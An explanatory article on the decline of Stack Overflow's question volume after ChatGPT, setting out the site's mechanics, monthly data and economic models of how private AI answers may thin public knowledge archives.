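# How question-and-answer communities change when people ask AI instead

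## How question-and-answer sites worked before generative AI, and where Stack Overflow stands now

A question-and-answer community is a website where users post questions in public, other users answer them, and the exchange stays online for anyone to search. The best-known example is Stack Overflow, which the software developers Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened in 2008 for questions about programming. It became the model for Stack Exchange, a network of sites that run on the same software and each cover one subject, such as mathematics, cooking or photography. By mid-2025 Stack Overflow alone held more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers, nearly all written by volunteers. Prosus, a Dutch internet company, bought Stack Overflow in 2021 for $1.8 billion.

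On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in private and within seconds, including questions about code. Stack Overflow's users posted about 109,000 questions that month. In September 2026 they posted 969. Researchers, programmers and Stack Overflow disagree about how much of that fall comes from generative AI (software that produces text or code on request) and how much harm it does.

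### Votes, reputation and closed questions

Anyone can read Stack Overflow without an account. Registered users can ask and answer questions, vote posts up or down, comment on them and edit them. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which puts a green tick beside it. *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) points out that the tick shows only that the answer worked for the asker. Many askers never accept an answer, and those who do may not move the tick when somebody later posts a better answer.

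Votes also earn reputation points for the people who wrote the posts. An upvote gives the author 10 points, and an accepted answer gives its author 15 and the asker 2. Users with more points can do more on the site, from voting and commenting to helping with moderation. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) describes recruiters who look at candidates' profiles for evidence of skill. An asker in a hurry can offer at least 50 of their own points as a bounty for a good answer.

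Above the ordinary users stand moderators, volunteers whom the community elects. They lock or delete the worst posts and suspend people who misbehave, and the network's own philosophy is that they should step in as little as possible. (In 2023 many of them went on strike in a dispute over AI-written answers.)

Users with enough reputation do most of the moderation and can vote to close a question. Closing stops new answers, though the asker can edit the question and try to get it reopened. Questions can be closed as duplicates, too vague, or off-topic, and each community decides what counts as off-topic. Stack Overflow's *The War of the Closes* (2013) reports that, at the time, the cooking site rejected requests for recipes, the photography site rejected "fix my picture" questions, and Stack Overflow rejected large blocks of code posted with a request to find the fault. Stack Overflow also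 rejected questions that invited opinions for most of its history, until it opened opinion-based questions to all users as an experiment on 19 February 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Strict closing keeps the archive tidy but is hard on newcomers whose first question is closed.

Reddit is more loosely organized, with a great many forums, called subreddits, that each have their own volunteer moderators and rules. A post can be a question, a link, a joke or a complaint, and the replies branch into conversations. Votes determine which replies appear first, but there's no built-in accepted answer. A commentator interviewed by Techzine thought this difference might affect how each site fares against AI, because engineers go to Reddit for discussions with other humans, whereas a machine's reply to a technical question is often good enough.

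Wikipedia differs more fundamentally because its articles don't depend on anyone asking a question. Editors write and revise shared articles on whatever they think is missing or wrong. When people turn to a chatbot instead, Wikipedia loses a visit and perhaps a future editor, while Stack Overflow loses the question and the page that would have grown from it.

### The life of one question

Suppose a beginner using pandas, a Python library for handling tables, can't get two tables to merge. She searches, finds nothing that fits, and posts the error message with a few lines of code. A stranger edits her title so that other people can find the question, and someone else asks in a comment which version she has installed. She gets two answers, tries both, accepts the one that works, and upvotes the other because its explanation is clearer. Two years later, another user searches for the same error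 and finds her page. Without posting anything, he reads the accepted answer, sees a comment warning that the method stopped working in a later version, and scrolls down to a newer answer that fixes the problem.

*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that about 10% of questions went unanswered and 42% drew a single answer. The median wait was 2.77 hours for a first answer and 4.47 hours for the answer the asker eventually accepted. Askers in the technical communities accepted an answer 59% of the time. Stack Overflow was quicker, with a median wait of 11 minutes in 2011.

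People on a question-and-answer site depend on each other's contributions. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that without questions a community has fewer occasions to produce knowledge, and without answers a question is of little use to the asker or to later visitors. Answering takes more than asking. An asker needs a problem and the patience to describe it, while an answerer needs expertise, time, some confidence and a sense of the site's rules. Answerers gain practice and reputation in return, but only while there are questions worth answering.

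Users' roles also change over time. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes how a newcomer usually asks something simple, comes back with a harder question, and months later answers another beginner. People who only read the answers benefit without taking part, and they have always far outnumbered those who participate.

### Who posts, and how much

Even among people who post, a small minority does most of the work. Kim and colleagues counted 926,739 users who posted at least one question or answer on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release. About 95% of them made fewer than ten posts in that year. The researchers sorted the rest by what they posted:

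| Group in Kim and colleagues' data | Rule (posts in the year before ChatGPT) | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity users | fewer than 10 posts | about 95% |
| Consumers | 10 or more, at least 80% of them questions | 1.2% |
| Producers | 10 or more, at least 80% of them answers | 2.2% |
| Hybrid users | 10 or more, a more even mix | 1.2% |

The producers number roughly 20,000, on a site with tens of millions of registered accounts. Earlier studies found the same imbalance. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A portals* (2019) cites an analysis of 63,863 questions in which only 7.8% of users had answered more than five questions and only 1.6% had asked more than five. It also cites a study which found that high-reputation users wrote most answers.

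Research on how AI has affected these sites often discusses four kinds of user. A new user has just joined or is posting for the first time. A casual user has posted only a few times and has little commitment to the site. A returning user has posted before and posts again. An established contributor has a long record, usually of answering, and often a high reputation score. These kinds overlap, since a casual user who comes back is also a returning user, and each study defines them slightly differently.

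In Kim and colleagues' scheme, for instance, a "consumer" sounds like a beginner but is someone who posted at least ten times in a year, which puts them among the most active 5% of users. Their low-activity group mixes first-time askers with veterans who have slowed down. Someone who joined in 2009, collected 100,000 points and wrote six answers in 2022 would land there. (Kim and colleagues did try other thresholds and got broadly the same results.)

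Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland sorted people by reputation, following 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Reputation is a good measure of standing, but it builds up over years, and old answers keep earning points after their author has stopped writing, so a high score is a poor measure of how active a person is today. Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University instead measured retention in seven Stack Exchange communities, as the share of newcomers still active a year after arriving, SmarterArticles reports. Results for this measure come with a delay, since nobody can yet know how many of the people who joined in the summer of 2026 will stay. A study that finds "experts are leaving" and one that finds "regulars are staying" may therefore concern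 different people.

### The monthly question counts

The usual evidence of decline is the number of new questions per month. This count comes from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. Two published snapshots of it, one from August 2026 and one from late October, can be checked against each other.

| Month | PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) | Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* |
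|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | not given | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | part-month | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | | 969 |
| October 2026 | | 808 up to the 24th |

At that pace, October would end with a little over 1,000 questions, though the later snapshot stops on 24 October. Users asked an average of 32 questions a day in September 2026, down from more than 8,000 on a typical day in 2017 (Stack Overflow, 2017).

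The database leaves out deleted questions, which distorts the monthly counts. Older months have had longer to lose posts, so both PPC Land, a marketing news site, and Patrick Cornelißen, who runs a German site about AI, conclude that the true fall is probably steeper than the chart shows. Most of the distortion may be in recent months. An earlier run of the query gave 25,566 questions for December 2024, and that count has since fallen by about 30%. But deletion can't explain every change, because the counts for some months rose between August and October, with December 2025 gaining more than 800 questions. Restored posts or a change in what the database holds could explain the increases.

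None of this changes much about a drop from 109,120 to 969, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to tell whether the decline has stopped. PPC Land noted that July 2026 had come in 34% above June, the first sizeable monthly rise in almost a year. In the October snapshot, July is instead 31% below June, so the rise was an artefact, or at least unreliable.

The timing of the decline gives some support to both sides of the argument. The number of questions had already fallen by almost half from its peak when ChatGPT appeared, partly because of the site's strict culture. When that earlier decline began depends on the measure. The busiest month was in 2014, but the busiest year was 2016, with 2.18 million questions, and PPC Land describes 2013 to 2017 as a plateau. The decline sped up after 2022, with yearly totals falling from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 788,512 in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981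 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of developers using AI tools in the company's annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

The company objects to being judged by this chart. "Stack is far from dead," its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026). He pointed to a private version of the product in use at more than 25,000 organisations and to data deals with AI developers. A post by the company's head of community, which Slashdot reprinted in *Stack Overflow* (2026), adds that 64% of respondents to the 2026 developer survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced ones and coming to check what an AI told them. A count of new questions does not measure reading,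 and the company publishes no full traffic figures that would show how much people still read the site. But a firm can earn money for years from an archive that hardly anyone adds to, so the company's financial health is not evidence that its community is healthy.

### Two methods for isolating the effect of AI

Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, because a chart of the decline after November 2022 doesn't show it. Two methods recur in the literature.

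Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate an effect. Suppose a programming site and a woodworking site each get 1,000 questions a week, and a year after a chatbot appears, the programming site gets 600 and the woodworking site 900. The programming site lost 400 and the woodworking site, where the chatbot had little effect, lost 100, so the chatbot's estimated effect is the difference, a loss of 300 questions a week. This assumes that the two sites would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. The estimate overstates the effect if the programming site was already declining faster, and understates it if woodworkers were also asking the chatbot.

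Interrupted time series needs no second site. It takes the trend before an event, extends it, and measures how far the later data depart from it. Say a site starts at 1,000 questions a week and loses 4 every week, so that it stands at 800 when a chatbot launches in week 50. On that trend it would reach 600 in week 100. Instead it drops at once to 700 and then loses 6 a week, ending at 400. The method splits the shortfall of 200 into a sudden drop of 100 and a steeper slope, 2 extra questions lost per week, which adds up to the other 100. In the notation that Kim and colleagues use, leaving out their terms for separate user groups and random error:

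$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Time}_t + \beta_2\,\text{Post}_t + \beta_3\,\text{TimeAfter}_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of questions in week $t$, $\text{Post}_t$ switches from 0 to 1 at the launch, and $\text{TimeAfter}_t$ counts the weeks since the launch. In the invented example $\beta_0$ is 1,000, $\beta_1$ is −4, $\beta_2$ is −100 and $\beta_3$ is −2. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed around the launch and any bend in the trend that would have happened anyway. Kim and colleagues fit their line to a single year, from November 2021. That is a short baseline for a site whose decline had already sped up in June 2020, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025). Researchers can check either method by pretending that the chatbot launched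 a year earlier and running the numbers again, which is called a placebo test. If the estimated effect is still large, some of the effect estimated for the real date is probably not due to AI.

### Three views of the decline

Some people think chatbots drain a shared resource because they answer questions privately, so the public archive stops growing and both later visitors and the AI models that learn from it lose out. Others think AI takes the easy, repetitive questions and leaves the hard ones to people, so the community is shrinking towards the questions it is best at. Still others think the decline was already well under way for older reasons, such as hostility to newcomers and an archive that already answers most common questions, and that AI sped it up.

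## The view that private AI answers drain a shared archive

If the beginner with the two pandas tables had asked a chatbot, she would probably have had a fix within seconds, but the user who hit the same error two years later would have found no page to read. People who think AI drains the public archive base their argument on this kind of loss.

The case for this view is strongest when AI answers are good, because then each person does best by asking in private, and the loss to the archive falls on later visitors who had no say. Economists call such a side effect an externality. Substitution, which means asking an AI system a question that would otherwise have gone to the community, has almost no downside for the person who does it.

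### From private problem to public page

*When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026), by an economist at Fairfield University, gives the most detailed account of how this could work on a question-and-answer site. It models a single community whose members both ask and answer questions. The model is theoretical, and its numbers are not based on data.

In each period, every member runs into one problem. A fixed share of the problems are routine, such as looking up the syntax of a function. Sun calls the rest "knowledge-enhancing" (novel, for short), because a public solution gives later readers something the archive lacked. An example is working out why a statistical method misbehaves when a policy starts at different times in different places. Only novel problems that somebody solves in public add to the archive.

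A member first tries to solve a problem without the community, using search engines, documentation, colleagues and now chatbots. Chatbots make success more likely for all problems, especially routine ones. If the attempt fails, the member decides whether to post. Writing a question takes time and may be embarrassing or expose private details, so posting is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer, multiplied by the answer's value, outweighs these drawbacks. A site that leaves more questions unanswered will therefore receive fewer questions, even from people AI couldn't help.

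Each answerer, meaning a member who volunteers to answer, can take at most one post per period. The chance that a post reaches an answerer is

$$\mu = \min\left(1,\ \frac{N}{Q}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of answerers and $Q$ the number of posts. With 50 answerers and 100 posts, half the posts reach nobody. With 150 answerers, every post reaches somebody and 50 answerers have nothing to do. An answerer who receives a post may still turn it down, after weighing the trouble of replying against a private reward (reputation, say, or enjoyment) and some satisfaction at adding to the archive.

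The archive then changes from one period to the next by

$$K_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)K_t + h_t$$

where $K$ is its size, $h$ the new knowledge, and $\lambda$ the share that goes stale as software changes, links break and search engines stop showing old pages. In a steady state new knowledge equals what goes stale, or $h = \lambda K$. An archive of 1,000 useful answers that loses 10% a year needs 100 new ones a year just to stand still.

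AI can lower $h$ in two ways, which Sun calls margins. On the flow margin, members post fewer novel questions, mainly because AI has already solved them. On the resolution margin, a smaller share of posted questions gets resolved, mainly because answerers have left.

### An example with 1,000 problems

In an example with invented numbers, a community's members have 1,000 problems, 600 of them routine and 400 novel. They post half of the problems they can't solve in private, and answerers never turn a post down. Before AI, members solve 50% of the routine problems and 20% of the novel ones in private. With AI, they solve 90% and 50%.

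| | Before AI, 200 answerers | With AI, 200 answerers | With AI, 65 answerers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts (routine + novel) | 310 (150 + 160) | 130 (30 + 100) | 130 (30 + 100) |
| Chance that a post reaches an answerer | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| Novel questions resolved in public | 103 | 100 | 50 |
| Steady-state archive, if 10% goes stale each period | 1,032 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Problems solved in all, in private or public | 580 | 870 | 805 |

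With 200 answerers, AI removes 58% of the posts but barely harms the archive. The site had been short of answerers, and with AI handling the routine questions, they get to every novel one. Most of the damage comes when 135 of the answerers also leave. Members have little reason to notice the damage, because even then they solve 805 problems in total, compared with 580 before AI.

Sun splits the loss between the margins by averaging the rates before and after. When only 65 answerers remain, 53 novel answers disappear, and this method assigns about 34 of them to the flow margin and 19 to the resolution margin. The split is an accounting method, as Sun acknowledges, and doesn't identify causes. If all 200 answerers had stayed, the loss would have been 3 novel answers.

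Sun expects AI to hurt Stack Overflow, where many questions are routine, more than MathOverflow, where mathematicians discuss research. A site with more routine questions loses more of them to AI. It also loses more answerers, because AI takes over more of the routine parts of their own work, which makes that work a better use of their time than answering questions.

### Why the ablest answerers go first

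In Sun's model, volunteering has the same expected payoff for every member, but abler members gain more from spending the time on their own work, so the ablest remaining volunteers are always the closest to leaving. Suppose volunteering is worth 10 to everyone, while their own work is worth 4 to one member, 8 to another and 9.5 to a third. All three volunteer. If AI then makes everyone's own work worth 1 more, the third member's rises to 10.5, and that member leaves.

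This result follows almost directly from the assumption about payoffs. If able people also enjoyed answering more, or earned more reputation per hour, the order in which people leave could reverse. The model also assumes that ability doesn't affect the quality of answers, so losing a site's best expert does no more harm than losing anyone else. If experts do leave first, as some studies of Stack Overflow suggest, the model understates the harm.

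Sun derives from this a test for whether answerers have left. If AI only took questions away, the same answerers would have fewer posts to answer and the share resolved would rise, as it does in the example from 65% to 100%. So if the number of posts and the share resolved both fall, answerers must have left. In the example, the share drops below its old level only when fewer than 84 of the 200 answerers remain. Sun treats it as an open empirical question whether posts and the share resolved have both fallen on Stack Overflow.

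The diagnostic depends on two conditions. The site must be short of answerers both before and after AI arrives, and a novel question must be no harder than a routine one for the person who happens to receive it. Sun defends the second condition with the example of a question about an old COBOL library, which would baffle a leading engineer today but be easy for the retired developer who used to maintain it. That defense is fair for obscure questions but less convincing for questions that are hard for everybody.

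Suppose instead that the community had 310 answerers, enough for every post, but they couldn't solve half of the novel questions. Before AI, they would resolve 230 of 310 posts, or 74%. With AI, they would resolve 80 of 130, or 62%. The number of posts and the share resolved both fall, even though no answerers have left. The cause is sorting, the change in the mix of posts when AI takes the easy ones and leaves the hard ones. Researchers can't use the diagnostic to distinguish sorting from an exodus unless they also count the answerers.

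### The minimum viable archive

An archive makes answering easier, because an answerer can adapt or link to what is already there. Sun assumes that with an empty archive, answering takes so much work that nobody answers, and so nobody posts. When the archive is vast, the AI tools that draw on it are so useful that even the least able member prefers to work alone. At some size in between, the site adds knowledge faster than old knowledge goes stale.

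Additions and losses therefore balance at two archive sizes. The larger is stable. If the archive grows past it, the AI tools improve, more members solve problems privately or stop volunteering, and the archive shrinks back. The smaller is a tipping point, which Sun calls the minimum viable archive. Just below it, answering takes too much effort, additions fall behind losses, and each loss makes the next answer harder.

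In Sun's numerical illustration, where the archive loses 15% per period, AI barely raises the tipping point, from 0.14 to 0.15 in arbitrary units. But it cuts the archive's stable size by about 41%, from 2.64 to 1.55, which leaves the site less room to absorb another shock. Even if all contributions stopped, the archive would still take 18 periods to shrink from 2.64 to the tipping point.

The model mostly supports a claim of gradual thinning, and supports a claim of collapse only for archives that start small. It may understate the risk to Stack Overflow, where monthly questions have fallen by 99%, far more than anything in Sun's illustration, though many of the lost questions were surely routine.

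The self-correction at the larger size also depends on AI getting worse when the archive does. If AI systems learned what they need elsewhere, for instance by running code and seeing whether it works, a thinner archive wouldn't send anybody back to the site, but it would also matter less.

### Gans on harder questions

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had considered the same worry two years earlier, when people feared that AI would cut off its own supply of training data. In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024), he concluded that it probably wouldn't.

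In his argument, every contributor likes to see questions answered, whoever does the work, and so is tempted to leave them to somebody else. The temptation is stronger when the next person is more likely to answer. Once AI has taken the easy questions, the next person is less likely to be able to answer each one that remains. Contributors then have less reason to wait, and they take on questions they would once have skipped.

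With $\hat c$ as the greatest personal trouble a contributor will accept, Gans's condition is

$$\alpha V + u - (C + \hat c) = \frac{\delta P}{1-(1-P)\delta}\,\alpha V$$

The left side is the payoff from answering now, which is the value $\alpha V$ of having the question answered plus the private reward $u$, minus the shared cost $C$ and the contributor's personal trouble. The right side is the payoff from waiting, where $P$ is the chance that a random contributor answers and $\delta$ discounts later rewards. Suppose $\alpha V$ is 10, $u$ equals $C$, $\delta$ is 0.9, and personal trouble is spread evenly between 0 and 20. Contributors answer when their trouble is below about 3.7. If AI answers every question with trouble below 2, that threshold rises to about 4.6.

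Contributors and AI together cover the range from 0 to 4.6, where contributors alone stopped at 3.7, and Gans is optimistic because of that wider range. But the contributors' own part narrows, running only from 2 to 4.6. This narrowing follows from the model and would occur with other numbers too. At the upper limit, a contributor gains as much from answering as from waiting. A higher limit means a smaller gain from answering there, so the gain from waiting must also be smaller, which happens only if other contributors are less likely to answer. In Gans's own model, then, people write harder answers but fewer of them. He counts the newly reached questions as extra training data because AI already handles the easy ones, but someone who cares about the public page has to count the easy ones as lost.

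Gans's model differs from Sun's in two further assumptions. The number of contributors is fixed, so nobody quits. Knowledge also never goes out of date, so an AI that has mastered a question never has to relearn it, as it might in practice after a new version of pandas.

Sun accepts the incentive Gans describes but weighs it against the loss of answerers. In the example, AI raises the share of posts that are novel from 52% to 77%, which should please answerers who care about the archive. If the original 200 answerers accepted 70% of the posts they saw, the remaining 65 would need to accept about 90% to keep the same share of posts resolved, which is a lot to ask of volunteers, though not impossible.

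Gans also warns that a site funded by advertising may lose too much revenue to stay open. Contributors' rewards may shrink too, either because fewer users remain to vote or because people resent giving their work to commercial AI companies for free. If those rewards shrank far enough, his conclusion would reverse.

### Knowledge collapse

In Sun's model, people solve more problems than before but don't publish the solutions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study the more worrying case in which people stop learning.

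They divide knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge, such as how stocks and bonds work, is shared. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk a particular investor can stand, concerns one person's case. A person's effort produces both at once, but that person gains only from the context-specific part, because any one contribution to the general stock is tiny. Their programming example is an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer gets a working system, while a clear write-up on Stack Overflow would mostly help others.

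AI agents that advice on the particular case remove much of the reason to make the effort. The general stock then stops growing, and it erodes as the world changes. In the model it follows

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + A_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where $X$ is the precision of general knowledge (how closely it pins down the truth), $A$ is what everyone's pooled effort adds, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast the world moves. If $X$ is 4, $A$ is 1 and $\Sigma^2$ is 0.05, the stock stays at 4. If effort halves, it drops to 3.67 in the next period. Context-specific learning is then worth a little less, since people need general knowledge to make use of it, and effort falls again.

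The size of this effect depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it brings them less. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the return to effort lowers effort by about 34%. Below it, more accurate AI shrinks the stock of shared knowledge but never traps it at zero. Above it, the stock collapses to zero and stays there if it falls below a tipping point, and more accurate AI raises that tipping point until no healthy steady state is left. In both cases, long-run welfare peaks at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, and very accurate AI does harm.

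Social media posts soon presented the paper as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, correct that reading and point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. They add that programmers may have moved their reasoning into private chats and company wikis, which a count of public posts would miss. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the paper's model are identical and don't overlap, and argues that adding older people would change its results on stability.

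The argument depends most on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. That is plausible for a doctor who can see the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease, but much less so when an AI agent repairs a broken script, because the script runs whether or not its owner understands it.

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume at first that AI creates no general knowledge. When they relax this assumption, the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of to zero. They note that AI can make real discoveries where a machine can check the results, as it can in much of programming. Their model therefore supports fears about Stack Overflow less strongly than their use of the site as an example suggests.

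The public archive still suffers if knowledge has moved elsewhere. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* describes a "quasi-enclosure", in which effort that might have gone into common pools instead produces privately controlled data. AI companies then offer that data back to people as a service. Total knowledge might even grow, but people could no longer find it with a search engine and read it for free.

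### Publishing AI-assisted solutions, or making AI less accurate

Sun proposes getting private solutions published. An AI assistant that searches Stack Overflow, finds nothing, and then solves the problem could ask the user to post the result. In the example, AI and other private means solve 200 novel problems per period. With 65 answerers left, publishing 27% of those solutions would bring the total per period back to 103. With all 200 answerers still there, publishing 2% would be enough. In Sun's own illustration, publishing a little over half of private solutions means the archive no longer has a minimum viable size.

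Reaching 27% could be hard. If the assistant recognised six novel solutions in ten and one user in five agreed to post, the rate would be 12%. Employers may not want their methods public, and some chats contain private details. In the model, published solutions also go straight into the archive unchecked. On a real site, the checking would fall to volunteers, who are already scarce. Publishing also doesn't help with the 50 novel questions that reach no answerer, because the model defines these as questions that private means failed to solve. Sun says a site has to keep its answerers for those questions, through reputation, visibility and community norms.

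Acemoglu and colleagues consider having a regulator add noise to AI advice, making it less accurate so that people still have a reason to learn. Their optimal policy for the high-elasticity case first suppresses AI advice entirely until general knowledge recovers, then permanently caps its accuracy. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the Stone Center's plain-language summary of the paper, presents both phases as necessary in general. According to the paper, however, the first is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge is still high, and the second is unnecessary if AI hasn't yet passed the best level of accuracy.

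The welfare measure also understates the harm of a moratorium, because it averages over an infinite future and so ignores whatever people lose during a temporary ban. In the 1,000-problem example, going back to the world before AI would restore 103 novel public answers and leave 225 more problems unsolved in every period. To set the cap, a regulator would also need to know an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi judge the policy politically infeasible, and it's hard to imagine a government requiring programmers' tools to make more mistakes.

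Each remedy is designed for its own model. Publishing solutions helps if people have them but don't share them, as Sun assumes. It would do little for Acemoglu and colleagues' problem, because AI advice in their baseline contains nothing general to publish. Less accurate AI would work in both models, since it sends people back to the site and to their own learning, but it would have much greater drawbacks than publishing.

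Acemoglu and colleagues find that one measure, pooling what people learn more widely, always raises welfare, and Kallel and El Louadi also favour it. But the level of AI accuracy that a community can tolerate before collapse grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge, so each tenfold increase in that number raises this limit by roughly the same small amount.

Paying contributors has limits, at least in Gans's model. A higher fee makes every contributor more willing to answer, but this gives each one more reason to wait for someone else to do it, so part of the money is wasted. Gans finds that an AI company paying for answers would leave some worthwhile ones unbought.

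## The view that the community shrinks to harder questions

In Sun's example, AI barely harmed the archive as long as the answerers stayed, because they had fewer routine questions and could get to every novel one. People who see the decline as healthy think the real Stack Overflow is likewise becoming a smaller but better community.

There is good evidence that questions have become harder on average. Whether the community is better off depends on how many hard questions remain and how much attention they get, and the evidence on both is much less encouraging.

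### Why some volunteers wanted fewer questions

Bill Karwin, who has used Stack Overflow since 2008, described the old workload in comments under hopeseekr's *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, a page of monthly question counts. The site received more than 7,000 questions a day at its peak, and Karwin estimated that this meant 100 to 200 new questions a day for every person who answered regularly. He rarely wrote more than ten answers in a day. People who tried to answer as many questions as possible kept their answers short, which askers took as impatience. Many askers left out basic details, and some eventually admitted that they had posted the wrong code.

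Karwin's ratio is too high for the site as a whole. It would mean the site had at most 70 regular answerers, but Kim and colleagues counted roughly 20,000 people who mainly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT. The ratio probably describes how the queue looked to the few people who tried to keep up with it.

TylerH (2026), who has helped to curate the site for more than a decade, goes further and argues that it should never have been so big. He guesses that at most 600,000 of the 24 million questions in the archive, or about 2.5%, are worth keeping, and that perhaps twice as many have helped more than one or two people. He finds that people now put more effort into their questions on average. He attributes this a little to the Staging Ground, a feature that filters out weak questions, and much more to people taking their low-effort questions to AI.

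These are the impressions of one curator, TylerH, but he gives a number that makes the view easier to test. He suggests that 10,000 questions a month might be a good target or maximum for the remaining volunteers. The site received about a tenth of that in September 2026. He calls the recent level "tolerable" because volunteers still have a huge backlog to tidy, but he thinks it is too low for a community that wants to last.

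### From basic to advanced

The most detailed evidence on the mix of questions comes from *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 30 Python questions per day from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it, 54,600 in all. Four trained people rated a separate set of 324 questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. All four agreed on 124, and the researchers used those to check an AI model, which then rated the whole sample.

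Before ChatGPT, basic questions averaged about 33% of all questions and intermediate ones 53%. Three years after its release, basic questions had fallen to 6.7% and intermediate ones to 35%, while advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%. Each weekly sample has only 210 questions, so any single week's percentages could be off by several points, but the shift continued for three years.

Han and colleagues also measured the cyclomatic complexity of the code in the questions, which counts the points where a program branches. A script that runs straight through scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. The average for Python was stable in the year before ChatGPT and then rose. Across the 13 languages with enough code to measure, though, complexity ended up only 4.9% above its earlier trend, while the share of Python questions rated advanced more than tripled. Perhaps questions became harder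 in ways that don't add branches, such as involving more tools at once. The AI ratings may also reflect something other than difficulty, such as length.

Han and colleagues expected AI to do best on subjects with plenty of training text, which they estimated from the number of earlier Stack Overflow questions on each subject. They compared the most-used fifth of tags (the subject labels that askers attach to their questions) with the least-used fifth. Among the popular tags, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions fell by 0.13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and the trend for intermediate questions fell by 0.14. The trend for advanced questions rose by 0.26 points a week, which adds up to about 40 points over three years. Among the rare tags, only the gain in advanced questions was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the loss of easy questions is almost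 entirely in subjects rich in training data.

The estimated changes for rare tags were −0.11 points for basic questions and −0.09 for intermediate ones, not far from the figures for popular tags, so the contrast is not that sharp. Rare tags make up only about 0.2% of all tag use, so their weekly shares vary a lot and even a real fall would be hard to detect. Easy questions may have declined at a similar rate everywhere, in which case most of the missing ones would still come from popular subjects, because people used to ask most of them there.

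Two other results support the researchers' explanation better. The number of questions fell in all 30 programming languages they examined, to about 80% below the earlier trend overall, and it fell faster in languages that had more questions before ChatGPT. Past volume accounts for about a quarter of the differences between languages. Han and colleagues also repeated their comparison of topics for an earlier period, 2019 to 2022, and found no similar shift away from popular topics.

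### Losing poor questions and writing better ones

The average quality of questions can rise because people stop posting poor ones or because they write better ones. Suppose a site gets 100 questions a month, of which 60 deserve 2 out of 10 and 40 deserve 8. The average is 4.4. If people take 40 of the poor questions to a chatbot instead, the average rises to 6, although nobody has written a better question. If people also write the remaining 20 poor questions more carefully, so that each deserves 3, the average reaches 6.3.

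The first of these increases comes from sorting, which saves volunteers some reading but adds no good questions to the archive. Better preparation improves the archive by giving later visitors a clearer page. This could happen when someone tries a chatbot first, rules out the obvious fixes, and then describes the remaining problem.

Xue, Wang and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (*Information Systems Research*), estimate that ChatGPT cut the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 14.09% on average, and by 27.88% by May 2023, while the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially. Simpler and weaker questions were the most likely to disappear. Quality still improved after the researchers accounted for this, and they suggest that askers spent the time ChatGPT saved them on better questions. They predict smaller and more specialized communities,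 which is close to what TylerH hopes for.

Other research is consistent with this view but doesn't separate the two causes. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports Gallea's finding that questions were more complex and better documented after ChatGPT's launch. Helic and Santos (2026), in *Stack Overflow is not dead yet*, compared the year around the launch with the year before it. By the end of May 2023, the average question had grown from about 39 lines to 43.5, after a long period with no trend, and the code in questions had also grown. In Python, questions about basic data structures fell from the largest topic, at 17.75% of the total, to the fourth largest, at 12.98%.

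### What votes, length and difficulty ratings measure

Xue's team had earlier read the evidence differently. *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, a conference paper by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), put the fall in questions at only 2.6%. Questions had become longer, less readable and more sophisticated, but the score per question had not changed, which the team took as a sign that quality had not improved. Other early work also found no change in votes per post, though better questions might be expected to get more votes.

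But a score depends on how many people read the question and how long it has been online, as well as on its quality. Kim and colleagues avoided vote counts because the public data give only the total up to the day the database was copied. Helic and Santos used a copy that runs to March 2024. By then a question from June 2021 had been collecting votes for almost three years, and one from May 2023 for only ten months. Average question scores fell by about half over their two years of data, and part of that fall must come from the age of the posts.

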